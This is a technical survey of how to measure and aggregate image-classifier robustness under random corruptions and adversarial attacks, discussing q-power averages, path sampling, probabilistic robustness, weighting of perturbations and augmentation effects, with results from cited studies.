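A tester can also divide losses by those of a reference model, as mCE does with errors. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes by the reference model can make its loss under one perturbation so large that the perturbation barely affects the score. Dividing loss increases instead can give a perturbation too much weight when the reference model's loss rises only slightly. For example, if light haze raises the reference model's loss by 0.01 and the tested model's by 0.05, while noise raises them by 1.0 and 0.8, the ratios are 5.0 and 0.8. Their average of 2.9 makes the tested model look fragile, mainly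 because of a negligible increase of 0.05 under haze.

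## Combining the results into one number

After putting the perturbations on a common scale, a tester still has a separate loss for each one. Testers usually combine these losses with a weighted mean, but adversarial losses can be so large that they almost entirely determine the result. A mean also assumes that attacks, like weather, occur a fixed share of the time, although an attacker can use whatever works best.

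### From the average to the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, treat the average and the maximum as two ends of one scale. For each image, they raise the loss to the power $q$, average it over random perturbations δ, and take the $q$-th root. They then average over the images:

$$L_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

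At $q = 1$, the formula gives the average loss under random perturbations. Higher losses count for more as $q$ grows, and in the limit only the highest loss counts, which gives the adversarial loss. Suppose an image has four equally likely perturbed versions, with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The formula gives 0.58 at $q = 1$, 1.00 at $q = 2$, 1.74 at $q = 10$ and 1.97 at $q = 100$.

The maximum is only meaningful if the perturbations have a size limit. Gaussian noise has none, so in principle it could turn any image into any other. Rice and colleagues suggest that an intermediate $q$ is more useful for Gaussian noise, because it gives weight to harmful noise without letting extremely rare draws determine the result.

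The experiment used three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on clean images, one on randomly perturbed images and one on attacked images. The random perturbations changed each pixel value by an amount drawn uniformly from between −0.03 and 0.03, not from a Gaussian distribution. The adversarial loss came from PGD attacks with 50 steps, ten restarts and the same limit on pixel changes. The networks date from 2021, so the figures illustrate the method, not current performance.

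| Training | Estimation method | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain sampling | 0.453 | 0.787 | 1.153 | 1.216 | |
| Ordinary | Path sampling | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | Path sampling | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | Path sampling | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

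The adversarially trained network has the highest loss at $q = 1$ and the lowest at $q = 100$. Its loss falls below the ordinary network's somewhere between $q = 1$ and $q = 10$, and below that of the network trained on random perturbations somewhere between $q = 10$ and $q = 100$. If a tester reports the loss at only one value of $q$, the choice of that value may therefore determine which network ranks best.

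### Estimating the loss for large q

Plain sampling draws random perturbations and puts their losses into the formula. This fails at large $q$ because a few very high losses make up nearly all of the average, and random draws rarely find them. Suppose one perturbation in a million has a loss of 10 and all the others have a loss of 0.1. The correct result is 0.10 at $q = 1$, 2.51 at $q = 10$ and 8.71 at $q = 100$. But 500 draws have only a 0.05% chance of including the harmful perturbation, so plain sampling almost always gives 0.1, whatever the value of $q$.

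The first row of the table has this problem. With 500 draws and $q = 1{,}000$, the formula always gives a result within 1% of the highest loss drawn, because the 1,000th root of 1/500 is 0.994. The figure of 1.216 is therefore close to the highest loss among 500 random draws, averaged over images.

Path sampling instead moves the draws gradually towards high losses. It uses a series of distributions

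$$p_t(\delta) \propto \ell(f(x+\delta),y)^t\,\mu(\delta)$$

where μ is the original distribution of perturbations. At $t = 0$ the draws are purely random, and as $t$ rises they favour harmful perturbations more strongly. Let $Z_t$ be the average of $\ell^t$ over the original distribution. The derivative of $\ln Z_t$ with respect to $t$ is the average of $\ln \ell$ under $p_t$, and $Z_0 = 1$, so integrating from 0 to $q$ and dividing by $q$ gives

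$$\ln\big(Z_q^{1/q}\big) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\ln \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\,dt$$

The left side is the logarithm of the wanted result for one image. The right side is an average of log losses, so the estimate is simply a geometric mean:

1. Start with a random perturbation and $t = 0$.
2. Raise $t$ a little and move to a new perturbation, drawn approximately from $p_t$.
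3. Record the loss, and repeat step 2 until $t$ reaches $q$.
4. Take the geometric mean of the recorded losses.

For pixel changes, Rice and colleagues make the moves with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the gradient with some randomness. A move that would leave the allowed range bounces back off its edge.

In the one-in-a-million example, the harmful perturbation becomes as likely as all the others combined at $t = 3$. With $q = 10$, about 30% of the recorded losses would be 0.1 and 70% would be 10. Their geometric mean is $0.1^{0.3} \times 10^{0.7} = 2.51$, which is the correct answer.

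Path sampling gives the ordinary network a loss of 4.991 at $q = 1{,}000$, still far below the 18.142 that PGD found. The sampler may have missed some harmful perturbations, but even a perfect estimate could be this low. If a loss of 18 required all 3,072 pixel values to move in the right direction, only about one random perturbation in $10^{925}$ would reach it, and these perturbations would contribute only about 2.2 even at $q = 1{,}000$. Larger images have many more pixel values, so getting equally close to the maximum requires a much larger $q$.

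The gap is much smaller for perturbations with few settings. When Rice and colleagues flipped, rotated, scaled and cropped the images, the ordinary network had a loss of 4.889 at $q = 1{,}000$, and the highest loss found during sampling was 5.625.

### How the weights decide the ranking

If a tester combines only the random and adversarial losses, with equal weights, the ordinary network scores (0.453 + 18.142) / 2 = 9.30 and the adversarially trained one scores 1.07. The adversarial loss makes up 98% of the ordinary network's score, so the random loss has little effect on it.

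If the adversarial loss has weight $w$, the two networks tie when

$$0.453(1-w) + 18.142\,w = 0.733(1-w) + 1.411\,w$$

which gives $w \approx 0.016$. At a weight of 1% the ordinary network wins, 0.63 to 0.74. At 2% it loses, 0.81 to 0.75. A score with equal weights for noise, haze, snow and adversarial perturbations gives the last of these 25%, so on losses like these it would mostly rank networks by their adversarial loss.

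The ordinary network's average adversarial loss of 18 corresponds to a probability of about one in 76 million for the correct class. Halving that probability would add 0.69 to the loss, which is more than the network's random loss, but would make no practical difference to the classifier's users. The adversarial loss also depends on the scale of the logits, so the tester should fix the temperature before choosing weights.

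### Alternatives to the weighted mean

The table shows the results of applying five methods to the same random and adversarial losses. The last column gives the adversarial weight above which the adversarially trained network beats the ordinary one.

| Method | Ordinary | Trained on random perturbations | Adversarially trained | Weight at which the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.30 | 7.32 | 1.07 | 1.6% |
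| Maximum | 18.14 | 14.24 | 1.41 | no weights |
| Mean with losses capped at 2.30 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 2.87 | 2.40 | 1.02 | 16% |
| Mean rank | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33% |

The maximum loss needs no weights, but here it equals the adversarial loss, so the random loss has no effect on it. The maximum is more informative for perturbations of similar difficulty, such as haze and snow, where either could cause the larger loss.

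A cap limits how much one very confident mistake can add to the average loss. The table uses a cap of 2.30, the loss from giving ten classes equal probability. The tester should cap each image's loss before averaging, but the table caps the published averages, so its figures are approximate. Capping makes the ordinary network and the one trained on random perturbations look almost equally bad under attack, although their losses are 18.1 and 14.2. It can also reward overconfidence. If a classifier labels 95% of a group of images correctly, giving its predicted class a probability of 0.95 results in an average capped loss of about 0.16, while a probability of 1 lowers it to about 0.12.

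The geometric mean reflects relative changes in the losses, so halving any loss has the same effect on the score if the weights are equal. It also solves one problem with mean corruption error. Dividing by a reference model's losses can no longer change the ranking, because it scales every model's score by the same factor. But the geometric mean gives too much credit for reducing losses that are already tiny. For example, reducing the loss under light haze from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as reducing the loss under snow from 10 to 1.

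Ranks ignore the size of the differences, and they depend on which models are in the test. If only the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks are compared, each ranks first once and they tie with a mean rank of 1.5. Adding the third network puts the adversarially trained one ahead of the ordinary one, with a mean rank of 2.0 against 2.5, although neither of them has changed.

Reporting the losses separately avoids all of these problems. It also shows that the network trained on random perturbations beats the ordinary one on both losses, and therefore under any weighting. Only the choice between that network and the adversarially trained one depends on how much attacks matter. If a single number is needed, for example to rank hundreds of models, the tester should publish the separate losses with it so that readers can try other weights.

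### Mean accuracy and coefficient of variation

Some testers report both the mean of the results and how much they vary across perturbations. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) use the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They tested three types of network on 69 versions of a set of CIFAR-10 images. One version was clean, and the others had salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise or rotation, often two of these in succession. They applied the pairs in both orders, since rotating an image before adding noise gives a different result from rotating it afterwards.

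They plot each network's mean accuracy against its CV and divide the plot into four groups around a reference network. The best group has a higher mean and a lower CV than the reference. The table shows some of their results:

| Network | Training images | Mean accuracy | CV | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Clean | 85.25% | 2.28% | 83.18% | 92.08% |
| AlexNet | Both kinds of noise | 89.67% | 1.04% | 87.96% | 91.38% |
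| ResNet-50 | Clean | 88.56% | 2.56% | 85.46% | 91.50% |
| ResNet-50 | Both kinds of noise | 81.97% | 0.12% | 81.72% | 82.18% |

Training on noisy images improved both figures for AlexNet. For ResNet-50 it reduced the CV by 95%, but the noise-trained network's best result was worse than the clean-trained network's worst. A low CV means only that the results are similar, and they can all be bad. An earlier version of the paper advises comparing the spread only between networks with similar means. Reporting the lowest accuracy alongside the mean is simpler, and would have shown immediately which ResNet-50 was better.

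The CV also changes if the tester reports errors instead of accuracies. Accuracies of 98% and 96% have a CV of 1%, while the corresponding errors of 2% and 4% have a CV of 33%.

### Similar perturbations counted separately

If every perturbation has equal weight, a kind of weakness counts for more when the test includes more perturbations that measure it. In a test with three types of noise and one type of snow, noise gets three quarters of the weight. ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs among its 15 corruptions, so these two families get almost half of the weight.

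Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure how far two corruptions test the same thing. They train one network on images with corruption 1, an identical one on images with corruption 2, and a third on clean images only. Let $R_c^{(k)}$ be a network's accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy, where $k$ is the corruption it trained on and 0 means none. The overlap is

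$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. Training on Gaussian noise raises this to 90%, and training on shot noise raises it to 85%. Training on shot noise therefore gives 45 of the 50 points gained by training on Gaussian noise, a ratio of 0.9. If the ratio is also 0.9 when the two noises swap roles, the overlap is 0.9.

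Laugros and colleagues found large overlaps among the noises, and also among corruptions that damage texture, such as noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. They then split ImageNet-C into two groups and compared corruption errors (lower is better):

| ResNet-50 training method | Noises, blurs and pixelation (8 types) | Other corruptions (7 types) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
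| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

All three special methods improved more on the first group than on the second, which includes snow and fog. ANT lowered the score by 21 points on the first group but by only 5 on the second. It beats AugMix overall because the first group has 8 of the 15 corruption types. AugMix would win if the first group's weight fell below one third. Assuming the group averages stayed the same, this would happen if all noises counted as one type and all blurs as another, because the first group would then have only 3 of 10 types.

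One remedy is to average within each family first and then across families. Another is to choose the corruptions so that none overlaps with the rest much more than the others do. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also applies this rule. Measuring overlap takes a lot of computing; Laugros and colleagues had to train thirty networks. A tester who already has results for many models could use the correlations between their losses on different corruptions as a guide, which takes less computing, though differences in overall quality between the models would raise every correlation.

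### When an average understates an attacker

Averaging over attacks is a more serious mistake than overweighting noise. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examines a platform that compared defences by their average accuracy over many attacks. Suppose one defence is 90%, 90% and 0% accurate under three attacks, and another is 50% accurate under all three. The first has the higher average, 60% against 50%. But an attacker who knows about the third attack will use it every time, and the first defence will fail on every image.

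DeepSec also averaged over different budgets and norms. Carlini objects that this average assumes a protocol that "no attacker would follow", in which the attacker first picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of $L_\infty$, 45% of $L_2$ and 5% of $L_0$ (the number of changed pixels), and then picks one of the attacks for that norm at random. A reported robustness of 60% would mean that this attacker fails 60% of the time.

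An attacker can do even better by choosing a different attack for each image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% against someone who can use both. For attacks $a = 1, \dots, A$ with losses $\ell_a$,

$$\frac1A\sum_a \mathbb{E}[\ell_a] \;\le\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[\ell_a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \ell_a\big]$$

The middle expression applies when an attacker must use one attack for all images. The right-hand expression applies when an attacker can try several attacks on each image and keep the best. AutoAttack applies the same idea to accuracy. Even the right-hand expression is only a lower bound on the true adversarial loss.

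One of DeepSec's developers defended the averages in a GitHub discussion, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). The developer argued that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP although neither is secure against every attack, so a statistical comparison is still useful. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy already allows such comparisons. For example, an adversarially trained network was about 45% accurate under $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and a defence called PixelDefend was 9% accurate, so the first is clearly better although neither is fully secure.

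Data on how often real attackers use each method would strengthen the developer's argument. Even then, the average would stay accurate only until attackers changed their habits, and publishing the test might lead them to do so.

An average is the right quantity when nobody chooses the perturbation to cause harm and the weights match how often each condition occurs. Suppose a road camera records clear images 90% of the time, haze 6%, noise 3% and snow 1%, with losses of 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 2.0 respectively. The expected loss is 0.27. The equal-weight mean of the three perturbation losses is much higher, at 1.13, because it excludes clear images and gives snow the same weight as haze. A low expected loss doesn't guarantee safety, because snow can last for hours and the car may be unreliable for a whole journey.

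### Tolerating a small share of errors

Probabilistic robustness is a compromise for testers who find the average too lenient and the maximum too strict. It measures how likely a random perturbation is to cause an error. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the idea to Webb and colleagues (2018) and counts an error whenever a wrong class's logit is at least as high as the correct class's. *PRBench* (2025) argues that probabilistic robustness is more practical than worst-case robustness because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level.

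Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set that level with a tolerance ρ. An image passes if the classifier labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its perturbed copies correctly, and the score is the percentage of images that pass. They extend the idea to losses in two ways:

- The quantile version ignores the worst share ρ of the perturbations and takes the highest loss that remains.
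- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, takes the mean loss over the worst share ρ.

Suppose 95 of 100 perturbed copies have a loss of 0.2 and the other five have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 0.39 and the maximum is 10. With ρ = 5%, the quantile is 0.2 and CVaR is 4. If the largest loss were 1,000 instead of 10, CVaR would rise to 202 but the quantile would stay at 0.2.

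Robey and colleagues criticise the $q$-th power approach because $q$ has no clear interpretation, while ρ = 1% plainly means that one perturbed copy in a hundred may fail. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with uniform random changes of up to 8/255 and a PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy, random | Images passing at ρ = 1% | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
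| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Their method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method does best at ρ = 1% and keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy, but it has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. So a classifier can withstand 99% of random perturbations on most images and still fail against nearly every adversarial one.

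The reason is that large images have many dimensions. In a linear model with random perturbations spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional $L_2$ ball, the worst 1% of them lower the correct class's lead by at least $2.33/\sqrt d$ times the most an attacker could achieve. That fraction is 4% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.6% for a 224 × 224 colour image. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with normally distributed inputs: for any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, whereas the loss from requiring full adversarial robustness does not. They present this as an advantage, but it also means that on large images a tolerance of 1% is much closer to the average case than to the worst case.

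Checking a small tolerance takes many draws. With 100 draws per image, an image whose true error rate is 2% would still pass at ρ = 1% about 40% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without an error. Webb and colleagues avoided needing so many draws by using multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages with a probability of 10% each.

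### Choosing the random distribution

Any score of this kind depends on the distribution of the perturbations, which testers rarely know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search for a harmful distribution within the budget. They describe the distribution as a mixture of several Gaussians and train a small network to adjust the mixture until the classifier makes as many errors as possible. The table gives the percentage of perturbations that leave the label correct, for a budget of 16/255:

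| Data set and network | Uniform distribution | Optimised distribution | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.60% | 88.32% | 9.27% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.62% | 97.83% | 8.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.17% | 60.16% | 2.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.23% | 78.08% | 4.69% |

The figures probably cover only images that the networks classified correctly before perturbation, because ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.42%. The networks perform almost the same under uniform noise, but the optimised distribution shows that VGG-16 is considerably more robust than ResNet-18 to perturbations of this kind.

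The new score still depends on how flexible the tester allows the distribution to be. In a separate run with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score was 95.15% when one distribution was used for all images and 89.71% when it could vary with the image and its label. If the search could put all the probability on a single perturbation for each image, the score would equal worst-case accuracy. Training may also miss the most harmful distribution, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true one, just as accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

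Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asks whether a successful attack reveals anything about random noise. The method draws random Gaussian noise, adds a push of strength κ in the attack's direction, and rescales the sum to the size of the attack. At κ = 0 the perturbation is purely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. As a reference point where the perturbation is still close to random, Rossolini sets κ to the fourth root of the number of pixel values, about 20 for ImageNet. At this κ, only about 5% of the perturbation's length before rescaling lies in the attack's direction.

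The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Rossolini designed the directional noisy attack to find directions that remain harmful when noise is added.

| Attack | Success rate | Error rate at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

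PGD succeeds on every image, but the errors it finds lie in such narrow regions that a little randomness usually avoids them. FGSM is a weaker attack, but it finds directions that are more relevant to random noise. An attack's success rate is therefore a poor substitute for a noise test, and a stronger attack can be a worse one. Except at large budgets, purely random search caused errors on far fewer images than the attacks did, even with 700,000 draws per image.

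Rossolini also found that when κ was low, the images most at risk were mainly those the network already classified with low confidence. Confidence on the clean image may therefore help identify images that random noise could affect, but it gives little protection against a deliberate attack.

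## What a score says about other perturbations and real conditions

A classifier can have a low perturbation loss because it tolerates many kinds of alteration, or because its training images contained alterations much like those in the test. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, but only the first kind of classifier is likely to cope with alterations missing from the test, such as glare or a dirty lens. Most studies of this problem report accuracy or error rates rather than losses.

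### Similarity between training and test images

Many training methods alter the training images at random, which is called data augmentation. Researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of the training set, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmented images can still resemble those corruptions. They trained each CIFAR-10 classifier with one type of transformation, overlaying several altered copies of an image, and tested it on motion blur. Geometric transformations improved the results considerably, while colour changes did not help. No classifier had trained on blur, but overlaid copies of an image that have been shifted look much like motion blur.

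To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer $h$ of an ordinary network:

$$\phi(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

They then sample 100,000 augmentations $a$ from a training method and find the one closest to the average effect of a test corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_a \big\|\phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[\phi(c)]\big\|$$

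They use the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error under impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

This distance was tested on 512 training methods, made from all combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The distance did not predict error under brightness changes, or how the training method AutoAugment performed under fog. It may therefore be a poor guide to the haze part of a score.

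### Smaller gains on new corruptions

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To build such a set, called ImageNet-C̄, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C in the same feature space, including sparkles, a checkerboard and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets, and fixed the selection before looking at the results of other training methods.

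| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix mixes many transformations. The two methods score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps 60% of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth.

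Even these smaller gains depend on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the error by 31 points under one corruption and about 2 under another.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation and found no consistent decline on the new set, so it is not simply harder. A small vision transformer did better on the new set (41.1% error against 44.5%), while a large ResNeXt trained on weakly labelled images did slightly worse (39.2% against 38.1%).

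Mintun and colleagues deliberately picked unfamiliar corruptions, so the shrinkage is probably larger than it would be for an average new one. They recommend tuning on one set of transformations and testing on a dissimilar set. The four spare corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this. A tester who scores a classifier on Gaussian noise, haze, snow and adversarial perturbations should at least ask which augmentations the developers used, because a low noise loss is weak evidence of general robustness if the classifier was trained on noise.

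### Training on Gaussian noise

Training on noise can still help with other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise let ResNet-50 match the previous best results on ImageNet-C. They improved on this with ANT, which trains the classifier against the most harmful noise distribution it can find. ANT kept only about 40% of its gain when Mintun and colleagues tested it on new corruptions.

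The tuning matters because a network can adapt to one strength of noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, call this σ-overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that all had Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05, then measured its cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images at strengths from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both sides, so the network did worse on clean images than on images with noise near the training strength.

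This happens because almost every noise draw at σ = 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by nearly the same distance, about 2.8. The training therefore includes no examples much closer to the original image, and nothing in it keeps the loss low at those smaller distances.

Adding noise to only half of the training images largely solves the problem. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 80.5% with noise on every training image and 85.0% with noise on half of them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, noise on every image gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training (46.7% versus 47.5%), while noise on half of them gave 55.2%.

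A noise test at a single σ could therefore be misleading. If that σ matches the one used in training, the measured loss will be near its lowest point. Testing several strengths, including very weak noise, would reveal the problem.

### Adversarial training and the weather

Researchers long disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against ordinary corruptions. Kireev and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the size of the perturbations used in training, which earlier studies mostly left unadjusted because they tested existing models. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training with $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, while the usual limit of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%.

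The best $L_2$ budget, 0.1, gave 83.4% accuracy. The average corruption in CIFAR-10-C moves an image more than ten times as far as that budget allows, so $L_2$ training also helps against perturbations much larger than those used in training. The benefit was much smaller on the ImageNet subset, where $L_2$ training raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%.

These averages hide opposite effects on fog and snow. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C:

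| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise on all images | Noise on half | $L_2$ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Snow | 82.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 58.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 78.8% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 90.2% |

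All three special methods raise accuracy under snow and lower it under fog. The gain under snow is somewhat uncertain because another table in the paper lists ordinary training at 84.7% instead of 82.8%, though the lower figure fits the reported average better. The loss under fog is too large for a discrepancy of that size to matter, and Ford and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own networks.

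In a combined score, the gain under noise would hide the damage under fog. With equal weights for Gaussian noise, snow and fog, adversarial training reduces the average error from 27.2% to 17.5%, even though the error under fog almost doubles, from 11.5% to 22.5%. Including adversarial perturbations in the score would make the adversarially trained network look even better, but that network would be the worse choice for a foggy road if real fog has the same effect as simulated fog.

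Larger budgets lower accuracy further. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, which is common in research on attacks, accuracy is 61.5% under fog and 81.3% under snow. At a budget of 1, it is 54.1% under fog and 75.0% under snow.

The damage under fog is avoidable. AdvProp is a form of adversarial training that normalises clean and attacked images separately inside the network. It reached 88.2% accuracy under fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and 86.9% under snow. Under Gaussian noise it reached only 77.0%, lower than the other special methods but still 30 points above ordinary training.

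### Different winners under attacks and corruptions

Network design also affects robustness to noise, weather and attacks differently. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 network designs trained on ImageNet with closely matched settings. The five most robust designs under AutoAttack were all vision transformers, while the five best on ImageNet-C were all convolutional networks. Choosing the top designs on a noise or weather test would therefore have missed those that best resisted attacks.

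Even changing the attack budget could reverse a comparison. The transformer DeiT beat the convolutional network ResNeXt under PGD with a budget of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

Data augmentation usually improved results on natural corruptions but lowered robustness to the worst of several attacks. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet had the same two effects. It raised the corruption score of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 29.9 to 50.2 (higher is better).

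Adversarial training made convolutional networks less robust on ImageNet-C and transformers slightly more robust. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, which suggests that the perturbations used in training were large, so the result does not contradict the gains that Kireev and colleagues found with small ones. Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with perturbations limited to 0.5/255. It lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, while its corruption score rose from 41.5 to 48.5 and its robustness to the smallest attacks rose from 18.7% to 75.8%. It still had almost no resistance to the largest attacks.

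### The explanation by spatial frequency

The level of detail that a network relies on may explain part of the pattern. An image is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies.

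Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, compare the two with a signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency $r$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(r) = \frac{\text{energy of the image at } r}{\text{energy of the perturbation at } r}$$

If an image's energy falls with the square of the frequency, its signal-to-noise ratio under Gaussian noise is 100 times lower at ten times the frequency. Luo and colleagues found that the ratio declines similarly under several corruptions and attacks, including FGSM and PGD. A network that relies on low frequencies should therefore be more robust to these perturbations, but it cannot reach high accuracy using low frequencies alone.

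To measure this reliance, they divide the spectrum into eight bands and run the classifier on images containing each of the 256 possible combinations of bands. They calculate how much each band reduces the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the combinations of the other bands. A final score gives more weight to low frequencies.

Across many ImageNet models, this score correlated with mean corruption error and with changes in confidence under Gaussian noise, blur, FGSM and PGD. However, Luo and colleagues chose the weighting that correlated best with robustness, so these correlations are not an independent test of the score. The attack budgets, from 0.1 to 0.2, were also several times the usual 4/255 or 8/255.

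The theory helps explain why haze is different. Take uniform haze with transmission $t$, which changes the image by $I - J = (1-t)(A - J)$. The airlight $A$ is constant, so it affects only the average brightness. At every other frequency, the perturbation is a scaled copy of the image itself, and

$$\mathrm{SNR}(r) = \frac{1}{(1-t)^2}$$

At $t$ = 0.4 the ratio is about 2.8 for both coarse and fine detail, so relying on low frequencies gives no advantage. The fog in ImageNet-C also adds a smooth cloud texture, which puts more of the disturbance at low frequencies. A network that has learned from noise to ignore fine detail depends more on these low frequencies, which the fog disturbs most. This fits the results of Kireev and colleagues, but Luo and colleagues did not test fog.

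Attackers can fool networks by changing an image's low frequencies. A classifier may have a low perturbation loss under Gaussian noise because it ignores fine detail, which would not protect it from such an attack.

### From synthetic corruptions to natural images

In 2020, Taori and colleagues observed that improvements on synthetic corruptions do not necessarily carry over to natural changes in the data. But the following year, Hendrycks and colleagues gave an example where training that helped against simulated blur also helped on photographs with real blur. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both can be right, because gains should carry over when the network represents the synthetic and real changes similarly, and the two groups used different synthetic and real changes. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real photographs.

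Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on two natural data sets. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of the same classes. The table shows accuracy:

| Training | Synthetic corruptions | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gaussian noise on half | 55.2% | 5.7% | 32.6% |
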